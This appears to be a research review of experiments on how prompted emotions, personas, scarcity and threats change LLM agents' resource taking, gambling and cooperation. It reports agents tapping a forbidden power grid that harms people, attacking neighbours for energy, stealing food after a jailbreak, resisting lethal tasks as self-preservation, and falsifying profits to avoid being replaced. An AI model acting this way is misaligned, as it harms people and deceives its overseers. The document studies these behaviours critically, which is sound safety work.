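# How prompted emotions and personas affect resource acquisition by LLM agents

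## What the experiments change and what they measure

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text one word fragment at a time, picking each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. An LLM agent is a language model that acts over several steps in an environment, using tools or a fixed list of moves. Companies have begun to test these agents as shoppers, sellers and negotiators, and researchers have begun to study how much incidental features of the prompt affect the way agents handle money and other resources. The researchers tell an agent that it is angry or that it is a ruthless trader, or they describe the same choice in different words. Then they count how often it gambles, shares, closes a deal or takes resources from another agent.

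Resource acquisition means taking money, energy, territory or access for oneself, whether or not this is permitted. AI safety researchers care about it because resources help with almost any goal, so even a system with a harmless-looking goal could have a reason to gather more than its users want. If one sentence about fear or greed can raise or lower that tendency, a safety test without that sentence may miss the effect.

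### How a prompt becomes an action

An agent usually receives a system prompt with standing instructions before its task, then further text at each step. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a system prompt that lists the rules. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, a cell with an energy source gives 50, and an agent dies if its energy drops below zero. An agent may share energy with a neighbour, or attack and kill the neighbour to get its energy. Each turn, a program sends the model the agent's current energy, a list of what lies nearby, any messages from other agents and the model's own notes from the last three steps. The model writes a summary and some "thoughts", then fills in a short form with its next move, whom to share with, whom to attack, what to say and what to remember.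 The program reads the form, updates the grid and composes the next message.

The model receives only text in this loop, so a sentence about anger reaches it in the same way as the rules about energy. That sentence can shift the probabilities of everything the model writes next, including the entry in the "attack" field. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text, but at 0.7, the value Masumori and Ikegami used, it sometimes picks a less probable one. The same prompt can therefore lead to different actions, so experimenters have to repeat each condition.

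When agents negotiate in free conversation, their offers and decisions have to be extracted from the text. In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), buyer and seller agents haggled in ordinary sentences. One helper model extracted the seller's price and another decided whether the buyer had accepted, refused or continued talking, so a helper's mistake would be recorded as an agent's choice.

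An agent can give a readable action without understanding the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on the rules of a racing game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race in only 22.2% of cases and the expected payoff in 16.7%. If a model like that plays differently after an emotional sentence, the sentence may have changed a guess rather than a calculation.

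### Emotion, persona and framing

The opening example in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) is a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. A neutral prompt states the task and assigns no emotion or character. The example wordings below show how an experimenter could change the neutral prompt.

| What changes | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral prompt) | Choose A or B. A: you receive $5 for certain. B: you have a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. |
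| Emotion | You are feeling afraid. Choose A or B. A: you receive $5 for certain. B: you have a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. |
| Persona | You are a retired accountant who has never placed a bet. Choose A or B. A: you receive $5 for certain. B: you have a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. |
| Framing | You already hold $5. Choose A or B. A: keep it. B: hand it back for a ticket with a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. |

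An induced emotion is an emotional context that experimenters give a model through an instruction, a story or an internal intervention. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The internal intervention is activation steering, which adds a direction vector to the model's internal activations while it runs to push its output toward a concept such as fear. A persona is a character, role or set of traits that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Framing is the wording or setting of a decision whose options and payoffs stay the same. In the last row of the table, the agent still ends with the same $5 or the same chance of $100, but option B now looks like giving something up. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) traces the idea of framing to Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 work on human choice.

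Prompts rarely change only the emotion. Luca et al. gave their angry agents the label "Emotion: ANGER" but also told them to respond firmly and resist aggressive discount requests, so an agent that bargained firmly was following its instructions. When they repeated the experiment with the emotion alone, angry buyers facing neutral sellers closed 0.39% of deals, compared with 0.46% with the full text, so the behavioural instruction explains little of the low deal rate.

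In other designs, the prompt still permits or orders the behavior being measured. One "pressure" message in *Under Pressure* (2026), a test of small models on coding tasks, includes the words "A narrow shortcut is acceptable", which gives permission as much as it applies pressure. The greedy persona prompt in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) instructs the agent to choose the highest resource amounts possible and sets a target of more than 200 units, so high consumption under that prompt measures obedience to instructions.

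The categories also overlap. Masumori and Ikegami treat "You are a player in a simulation game" as a change of framing, but the sentence also assigns a role. The emotion can be the user's instead of the agent's. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the distress of the user asking for advice.

### The games

Much of the evidence comes from a few games that economists designed for people. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to another, who has no say, so a player who wants only money keeps everything. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a version for GPT-3.5 with €10 to divide, and *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) uses $100, with an anonymous coworker as the other player.

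In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder can accept or refuse it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, but people often don't, as Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze found in the 1982 experiments that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits as the first. A generous offer is harder to interpret here than a gift in the dictator game, because the proposer may be motivated by fairness or by fear of refusal.

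In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In general, the payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the lone defector's payoff, R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, P is each player's payoff when both defect, and S is the lone cooperator's payoff. If the game is repeated, players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

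The public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. Each of n players holds an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pool; the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally. A player's payoff is

e − c + (r/n) × (the sum of all contributions).

With three players, 10 units each and a multiplication factor of 1.5, each unit a player contributes returns only half a unit to that player. If all three contribute everything, each ends with 15. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 20 and the others with 10 each. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used a three-player version with assigned personalities.

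The last task is a sure amount against a lottery, and it involves no other player. The expected value of a lottery is its prize times its probability, so a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, $5 more than the sure option. For a prize G with probability p and a sure amount S, the difference is ΔEV = pG − S, and a risk-neutral agent gambles whenever it is positive. Tak and colleagues vary the amounts, record how often the model gambles and fit a curve:

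P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ·ΔEV + b))).

The parameter b measures a general readiness to gamble, and τ measures how strongly the choice depends on the money. One frightened agent might have a lower b and still gamble, but only when offered a better deal, while another might have a τ near zero, so that its choices no longer track the payoffs.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

These tasks measure at least four different things, so they don't fit on one scale from meek to grasping. Risk taking is accepting a chance of a worse result for a chance of a better one. Cooperation is giving up some gain so that others, or the group, do better. Bargaining success is reaching an agreement, and on good terms. Resource acquisition is what the agent takes for itself. Less cooperation does not always mean more resource acquisition. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents that both defect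 end up with less than two that both cooperate.

The haggling experiment by Luca and colleagues measured price concessions separately from completed deals. It covered 350 real products and five models that were old by the time of publication in August 2026: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sellers cut their price fastest when facing an angry buyer, by about 13% of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5% for a happy buyer. But angry buyers closed a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 28.91% for happy buyers. Measuring concessions alone would therefore make anger look like a strong bargaining position.

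Even bargaining success has two measures, the share of deals closed and the discount on those deals. Fearful buyers closed only 3.52% of deals, but they got 17.4% off the retail price when they did, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers.

In half the runs, the buyer's budget was 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, so no deal could respect both sides' limits. The overall deal rate could therefore exceed 50% only if a buyer or seller broke its limit. The fearful buyers' discount covers only the few talks that ended in a deal. The concession figure is an average per round, so if sellers concede most in the early rounds, shorter talks will show larger average concessions. Talks with angry buyers lasted about 6 turns, and those with happy buyers nearly 14. These caveats do not change the finding that angry buyers did badly.

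Risk taking in one setting does not always predict risk taking in another. In the race that Pham and colleagues study, companies choose each round between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development that may cost the winner everything. In an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han, people chose among gambles before playing this race. Their choices had almost no relation to how often they later played unsafe. The correlation was −0.015 among 341 participants, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Given this result in people, there is no strong reason to assume that a language model's choices among gambles predict how it will act in a competition.

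Few studies directly measure whether agents take resources. Masumori and Ikegami count attacks for energy, *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) counts how often agents tap a forbidden power grid, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines the overuse of a shared energy supply. Most of the other evidence is indirect. The dictator game comes closest because the agent does keep money, but the experimenter provides the money and allows any split. Keeping $90 of $100 therefore doesn't show whether the agent would take $90 from an account it was told to leave alone. Lottery choices are even less direct evidence, because an agent that refuses every gamble may still take whatever it is certain to get.

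### Reading the numbers

The same change in a rate can look large or small depending on whether it is reported in percentage points, which subtract one rate from the other, or as relative change, which divides that difference by the starting rate. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence about a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate in a two-agent trial without food fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. That is a drop of about 67 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms. The two measures can differ greatly when the starting rate is near zero. For example, happy buyers' deal rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than angry buyers', or 74 times as high.

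Neither figure includes the number of trials, but all the attack rates in that comparison are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, attacks fell from five to one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives about an 8% probability of a split at least that uneven by chance.

For scores, as opposed to rates, many papers report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Shin and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 how strongly six models encouraged a user to go ahead with a rash decision, such as quitting a stable job. When the user expressed distress, the average score rose by 12.9 points (d = 0.51). GPT-5.5's average rose by 13.2 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 22.6, but d was 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and only 0.86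 for Gemini because Gemini's scores varied more. A large d can therefore reflect either a large shift or just very consistent scores, so a low temperature can inflate it.

The same experiment shows why a neutral control has to match the emotional condition in everything but the emotion. People tend to express distress over several messages, so Shin and colleagues presented the same facts in one message (average score 12.2), over several messages without emotion (18.6), and over the same number of messages with distress (31.5). If they had compared only the first and last conditions, the whole 19.3-point difference would have looked like an effect of emotion. A third of that difference appeared when only the number of messages changed, although this smaller increase could have been due to chance (p = 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

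Many studies have a weaker control. Luca and colleagues drop the emotion section from the neutral agent's prompt and attribute any remaining difference to the emotion. That inference seems too quick, because the neutral prompt is also shorter and lacks an instruction to keep up a manner throughout the conversation. Their comparison of angry with happy buyers is safer, because both prompts contain an emotion section. Pham and colleagues use both kinds of baseline, a prompt with no persona sentence and a prompt with a bland sentence of matching length.

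A manipulation check tests whether an intervention produced the intended state. Luca and his co-authors asked seven people which emotion they perceived in the agents' messages, and the answers matched the assigned emotion in 72% to 86% of cases. The agents therefore mostly sounded the way they were prompted to, but this doesn't show that their dispositions changed. A disposition is the pattern of what a model would do across a range of situations, and an agent that sounds angry and refuses deals on instruction may have the same disposition as before.

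## Taking forbidden resources under scarcity and simulated guilt

For *Survival at Any Cost?* (September 2025), Mohammadi and Yavari built DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which agents could take a resource that their instructions forbade them to take. They tested the effect of scarcity by changing how much energy the agents started with. They also tested an induced emotion by telling some agents that they felt guilty after breaking the rule.

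### The rules of DECIDE-SIM

Four agents, all running the same model, play for 13 turns. Each starts with a store of power, loses 1 unit per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. An agent takes one action per turn. It can draw 0.5 to 5 units from a shared battery, tap the city's power grid for 10 units, give power to another agent, send a message, invite others to meet, wait, or move. It can draw only in the battery room, tap only at the grid access point, and give power only when it and the recipient are both at a discussion table. Because moving takes a turn, an agent can't tap the grid on one turn and give power away on the next.

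According to the system prompt, the grid powers hospitals and homes, and using it "directly harms humans" and is "a major ethical violation". The prompt assigns no emotion or character, but it pushes the agent toward survival by making that its primary goal. It also warns against "endless negotiation" because each turn of talk uses power, although every other kind of turn does too. When an agent's power falls below 5 units, the program adds a warning that the agent is in a personal crisis.

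In the high-resource starting condition, each agent has 30 units and the battery holds another 30. Both figures are 15 in the medium condition and 10 in the low condition. Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole game, so four agents need 50. In the medium and high conditions, each agent starts with more than 12.5 units and can survive by doing nothing. In the low condition, the four agents and the battery hold exactly 50 units in total, so all four agents can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. If one agent draws the maximum of 5, the other three have to share the remaining 5 units when they need 7.5. At least one of them will then run out, unless the first agent gives back its surplus or an agent taps the grid.

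An equal share of 12.5 units may be slightly too small. One agent that started with 30 units mentioned having 29 on its first turn, so the program seems to deduct 1 unit before every turn, including the first. If so, the thirteen deductions would use up 13 units, equal shares would leave all four agents half a unit short at the end, and at most three could survive without the grid. The medium and high conditions don't have this problem, because 15 units are enough either way.

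### What eleven models did

Mohammadi and Yavari ran each model ten times in each condition. All 11 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so they are now well behind the frontier. The table shows the average number of grid taps per run by all four agents combined, and the share of agents that survived the low condition.

| Model | Taps, high resources | Taps, medium | Taps, low | Survival, low |
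|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
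| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's four agents had 13 turns each and tapped the forbidden grid on 36 of those 52 turns (69%). They took 360 units that way, although the group needed about 50 to survive and started with nearly all of that.

Mohammadi and Yavari sort the models into three types. They call Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B "ethical" because these models almost never tapped the grid. They call Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B "exploitative" because these models tapped it often even when they had plenty. Models that tapped it more under scarcity are "context-dependent", with Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill as the main examples. The types overlap, since all three exploitative models also tapped the grid more under scarcity, and the five models in the middle of the table don't fit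 any type well.

Scarcity made a statistically significant difference for five of the 11 models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, every low-resource run had more taps than every high-resource run. But the choice of model mattered more. Scarcity never raised a model's average by more than 12 taps, while averages in the high-resource condition alone ranged from 0 to 26.6.

The increase under scarcity also doesn't closely match need. Gemini 2.0 Flash's count rose by 9.6 taps between the high and medium conditions, although an agent in the medium condition could survive without taking anything. It rose by only 1.7 more when there was a real shortage. Qwen-2.5-72B shows the same pattern less strongly, with increases of 7.9 and 3.7.

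One explanation is that the agents miscalculate how much power they need. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini agent with 16 units called its power "dangerously low", though it had at most nine turns left to power. This would fit a small Qwen model's trouble working out payoffs in the racing game. Another explanation is that a model whose stated goal is survival treats more power as always better. The counts can't distinguish miscalculation from a preference for hoarding, and the two would need different remedies. Adding a line that states how much power the agent still needs should reduce the taps if the agent is miscalculating, but not if it prefers to hoard.

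The models that obeyed the rule fared poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents emptied the battery in the low condition, but fewer than half survived. No Haiku agent gave power to another in any of the model's 30 runs.

### Guilt as a counter and a sentence

The guilt system consists of two counters, which Mohammadi and Yavari name after hormones. "Cortisol" stands for guilt. It rises by 10 when an agent taps the grid and otherwise falls by 1 per turn:

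C(next turn) = max(0, C − 1) + 10 × (1 if the agent tapped the grid, otherwise 0),

with a ceiling of 10. "Endorphin" stands for satisfaction and has the same ceiling and the same rate of decay. It rises by 8 when an agent gives or receives power, and by 5 for each turn an agent spends at the discussion table.

The counters affect the model only through text. When cortisol exceeds a threshold, the program adds a line to the agent's next message. The line begins "I feel a strong sense of guilt" and mentions "an impulse to rectify my mistake". High endorphin adds a similar line about satisfaction and connection to the group. Mohammadi and Yavari don't state the threshold, but they chose the decay rate so that guilt would last about three turns, which puts the threshold around 7. If the endorphin threshold is similar, two turns at the discussion table would trigger the satisfaction line (5 after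 one turn, then 4 + 5 = 9), even if nobody shared anything.

This is an induced emotion in the same sense as a prompt that tells an agent it is angry, except that it depends on what the agent has just done. The guilt line names an emotion, labels the tap a mistake and suggests making amends, so an agent that stops tapping may be following that suggestion. A plain reminder that the agent had tapped the grid and harmed people, with no mention of guilt, would have been a useful control, but Mohammadi and Yavari didn't run one.

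The paper tests the system on two of the models that used the grid most. In the low condition, forbidden use fell from 69% to 15% of turns for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-72B. The paper's introduction describes this as a reduction of "up to 54%", but that is the drop in percentage points. The relative reduction was larger, about 78% for both models.

In the logs, agents apologise and call meetings after a tap. One agent tried to give its power away immediately but failed because it was still at the grid. Such detours could lower the tap count by themselves, because an agent that walks to the discussion table to make amends has to spend another turn walking back before it can tap again.

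A stronger version also stores a memory of each tap, with the turn, the cortisol level and a note that the agent felt guilt. With this memory, Qwen's average in the low condition fell further, from 6.9 taps to 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Ten runs would give those figures if nine had four taps and one had three. Most likely, nearly every agent tapped the grid once and then stopped.

This makes sense, because the guilt line can't appear until an agent has broken the rule. By then, the agent can stop without risking its survival. An agent in the low condition is only about 2.5 units short, and a single tap yields 10, so one violation guarantees survival. The guilt system therefore mostly removed taps that the agents didn't need. A harder test would make each tap yield so little that an agent had to keep breaking the rule to stay alive.

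### The same directives in an ordinary prompt

Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a simpler intervention without counters. They added two directives to the system prompt: the agent feels guilty and wants to make amends when it taps the grid, and it feels satisfied and connected when it gives or receives power at the discussion table. They conclude that this is "far less effective" than the guilt system. These are the average taps per run, again over ten runs per cell.

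| Resources | Model | No guilt text | Directives in prompt | Guilt system | Guilt system with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Low | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen-2.5-72B | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

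The conclusion depends on the last row, where Qwen under scarcity made 20.8 taps with the directives and 6.9 with the guilt system. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Under scarcity, the directives cut Gemini's taps by 76% and the guilt system cut them by 77%. With medium resources, the two methods produced similar counts for Gemini and identical counts for Qwen.

With high resources, the directives alone did better for both models. Gemini's difference, 2.7 taps against 4.8, is probably real because it is about three times its standard error (the uncertainty in a difference between two averages). Qwen's difference is about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

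The version with memory beat the directives in five of the six rows, which is better evidence for the approach. But that version gives the agent a lasting record of its violations as well as a feeling about them, and the agents with directives had no such record, so the comparison doesn't show whether the guilt or the record-keeping caused the better results.

The claim about cooperation is weaker still. Mohammadi and Yavari report that the guilt system raised cooperative behaviour by over 1,000%, based on a "prosocial" score that rose from 0.2 to 10.94 for Gemini under scarcity. Their results table shows that this score adds the number of messages and invitations per run (10.9) to the rate of power gifts per turn (0.04), so gifts contribute almost nothing to it. Actual gifts rose from none to 2.3 per run. The plain directives led to 5.5 gifts per run, and they produced more gifts than the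 guilt system for both models in all three conditions. The gap was largest for Qwen with high resources, where the directives produced 19.4 gifts and the guilt system produced 1.0. The directives' advantage is perhaps unsurprising, because they tell the agent in advance that giving feels good.

Mohammadi and Yavari argue that timing should matter because an agent that knows it will feel guilty can plan around the guilt. They quote agents doing so, such as a Gemini agent that decided to tap the grid and then give some power away to feel better. They call this "transactional morality" and write that it never arises when guilt comes only after the act. That is plausible for a first violation, but by the second, an agent under the guilt system has also seen what follows a tap and could plan in the same way. Their evidence is a selection of log excerpts, and they give no count of how often such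 plans appeared in either condition.

*Gubernaut* (2026) describes a later controller meant to regulate the simulated affect of LLM agents, but it still lists this comparison, a test against a fixed instruction to stay calm, as future work.

Two other conditions each switched off one of the counters. Without guilt, Gemini made 33.1 taps in the low condition, close to its original 36.0. Without satisfaction, it made 8.8, about the same as with the full system. Nearly all of the effect on Gemini therefore came from the guilt line, and merely adding an emotional sentence was not enough.

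Qwen's results are less consistent. Under scarcity, the satisfaction line alone lowered its count from 31.3 to 20.3. With high resources, the line lowered the count from 19.7 to 4.3, close to the full system's 3.6. Mohammadi and Yavari write that removing guilt caused a massive increase in violations across all scenarios and models, but Qwen's high-resource result contradicts this. Since agents earn endorphin by staying at the discussion table, the satisfaction line may have worked partly by keeping them away from the grid.

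### Attacks and stolen food

Two other simulations from 2025 often appear alongside DECIDE-SIM as evidence of a survival drive, but they vary scarcity, danger and instructions rather than inducing an emotion.

The harshest test in Masumori and Ikegami's grid world places two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. One agent apologized to its victim before attacking. The other five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials.

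The attack rates are hard to compare with grid taps because the system prompt lists attacking among the available actions, and nothing forbids it or calls it unethical. An attack also can't save anyone for long, since the winner gains at most 20 units and still has no food. The test doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity because there was no matching trial in which the same two agents had plenty to eat. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally in longer runs with many agents and regrowing food.

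The widely quoted fall in compliance from 100% to 33% comes from a different test, in which agents don't take resources from one another. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps, either along a safe path or through a poison zone that would soon kill them. When the path was poisoned, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami treat the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task, but an agent might also turn back because it expects to die before reaching the treasure. The distinction between refusing a lethal task and killing a neighbour for energy matters for safety, because one behavior didn't predict the other. GPT-4o did both, but GPT-4.1-mini usually avoided the poison and never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Pro always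 entered the poison and attacked in half its trials.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Games*, put a robot in an isolated town with its owner and one other person. The model under test controlled the robot, and GPT-4o played both humans. Each character had 15 units of food, with no more to come, and needed three units a day to stay healthy. The instructions here push hardest toward taking, because the robot's prompt makes avoiding death its top priority and states that it is able to rob or steal other people's food.

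Even so, the main experiment produced little theft. Over three runs per model, an automatic detector counted an average of 4.33 violations for DeepSeek-R1, 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.33 for o4-mini and none for GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of DeepSeek-R1's violations were spying, and none was stealing. On average, the robots starved after one to three days with 8 to 12 of their 15 units of food uneaten. These leftovers look more like a failure to eat than the hoarding Chen and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek, since GPT-4o's robots also died with 12 units left.

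Theft became common when the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's safety training. The detector then counted between 8 and 19 thefts for each of four models, compared with none without the jailbreak. Extreme inequality also led some models to plan thefts in a separate test, where the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other person had 100. The researchers examined only the robot's plan for the first day. Across ten plans, DeepSeek-R1 had 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, while o4-mini had two thefts and DeepSeek-V3 had no violations. When the researchers added a prompt about ethics, none of the three models had any violations. As with Gemini in DECIDE-SIM, a few sentences of instruction achieved most of what a more elaborate system could be expected to achieve, though nobody tested whether the robot would have carried out its plans.

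### Scarcity and threats in newer models

Experiments from 2026 use more recent models and often better controls, though none of those described here induces an emotion either. *Draining the Energy Commons* manipulates scarcity most cleanly. In it, four agents running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 draw on a shared, self-refilling energy reserve, each with the goal of keeping its own electricity on. The researchers kept demand the same and changed only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models preserved the reserve when refilling could keep up with demand and drained it when refilling couldn't, even though a calculation showed that the agents could have sustained the reserve.

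The agents were allowed to draw on this reserve, so they broke no rule. They also didn't become much greedier on average. In the scarcest condition, demand was 1.2 times the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill, and average requests early in the run were 1.21 times that rate. The agents apparently kept asking for about what they needed and failed to cut back. Scarcity can thus lead to a destructive outcome even when agents try to take no more than before, which is a reason to be careful with the word "greed" in this literature.

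Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery, using eight models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were abundant, groups that couldn't make laws got through 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs. This fell to 5% when the lake shrank so that early savings could just cover later shortages, and to zero when it shrank further. Part of the reason for the zero is that the smallest lake can't feed five agents.

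Groups that could pass laws often proposed expelling a member to save food. In a variation with the same models and the same lake, Rehm gave the groups a stocked treasury at the start. Such proposals almost disappeared, and the groups redistributed the reserve instead.

Other results are less consistent. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by doing jobs. Halving the number of jobs shortened the time that the larger models stayed active, but the three small models stayed active throughout, and two agents became more efficient. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message. When other models judged the same messages, the ratio fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

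Some experiments threaten the agent's survival without making any resource scarce. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) told a financial agent that it would lose its job if the company made losses year after year. Four models from 2025 reported the accounts correctly in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in two of five. But the threat was also present in the profitable years, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. An agent might fake a profit simply to give the board good news, and only a run with losses and no threat could rule that out.

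Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) varied the threat of elimination in *MemeEconomy*. Their agents chose memes to post for points, and some faced elimination if they earned too few. All ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose harmful memes more often under threat, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the elimination rule rather than to the reward or threatening language.

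Sakib and colleagues also had three models advise a client instead of playing for themselves. The rate of choosing harmful memes rose in all three, by an average of 9.1 points. This complicates the self-preservation explanation, because the rate should have fallen if the models had chosen harmful memes to protect their own place in the game.

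## Emotional prompts and choices under risk

The guilt experiment combined an emotion with a rule, a shortage and three other agents. The effect of an emotional prompt is easier to see in a choice between a sure sum and a lottery, which has none of these complications. The results can also be compared with human choices, because psychologists have long studied whether fear and anger change how people gamble.

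### Fear and anger in people

*Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fear and anger have opposite effects on how people judge and respond to risk, although both are unpleasant. Fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people judged them optimistically and preferred risky ones. Angry people's risk estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference between fear and anger to the sense of certainty and control that anger brings and fear lacks.

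Later work supports a modest fear effect on average. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between fear and lower risk taking, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.45. Individual results ranged from −0.52, where fearful people took more risks, to 0.84. The average for simple gambles was only 0.14. If half of a calm group gambled, an effect of that size would mean that roughly 39% of a frightened group did.

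Newer results are weaker still. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans. The general pattern held for optimism about risk, but not for the preference between risky and safe options, which is what matters for gambling. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over?* (Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, 2025) found that emotions carried over into unrelated choices only in men.

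The largest test, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), used film clips to induce emotions in a study of 7,000 people. The clips had large effects on the targeted emotions but no detectable effect on how people gambled with real money. The study tests fear better than anger, because one condition covered fear and anxiety, while anger shared a condition with sadness and disgust.

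So a model that responded to fear as people do would become a little more cautious, or perhaps not change at all. A model that stopped gambling altogether would match the direction of the 2001 finding, but the effect would be much larger.

### The arithmetic of a gamble

Tak and colleagues built their lotteries from four sure amounts ($10, $20, $50 and $100), eight chances of winning between 30% and 70%, and ten expected values from 15% below to 15% above the sure amount, which makes 320 combinations. They also varied the wording and the order of the two options. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, in its "thinking" mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering.

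The curve described earlier predicts gambling from ΔEV, the difference in expected value. The full version replaces ΔEV with the difference in subjective value:

ΔU = w(p)·u(G) − u(S).

As before, G is the prize, p the chance of winning it and S the sure amount. The function u converts money into subjective value, or utility:

u(x) = x^ρ.

If the exponent ρ is 1, every dollar counts the same. If it is below 1, each further dollar counts for less, so a large prize is less attractive than its size suggests. The function w, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed, converts the stated probability into the weight the agent gives it:

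w(p) = exp(−β·(−ln p)^α).

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the stated probability. A larger β lowers every weight, as general pessimism about winning would. With β at 1, an α below 1 raises the weight of small probabilities and lowers the weight of large ones. At α = 0.5, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 18% and a 95% chance as about 80%.

One lottery in the grid offers a choice between $50 for certain and a 55% chance of $100. For an agent with ρ = 1 and accurate probability weights, the gamble is worth 0.55 × 100 = 55, so ΔU is 55 − 50 = 5. With τ = 1 and b = 0, chosen here for simplicity, the agent gambles about 99% of the time.

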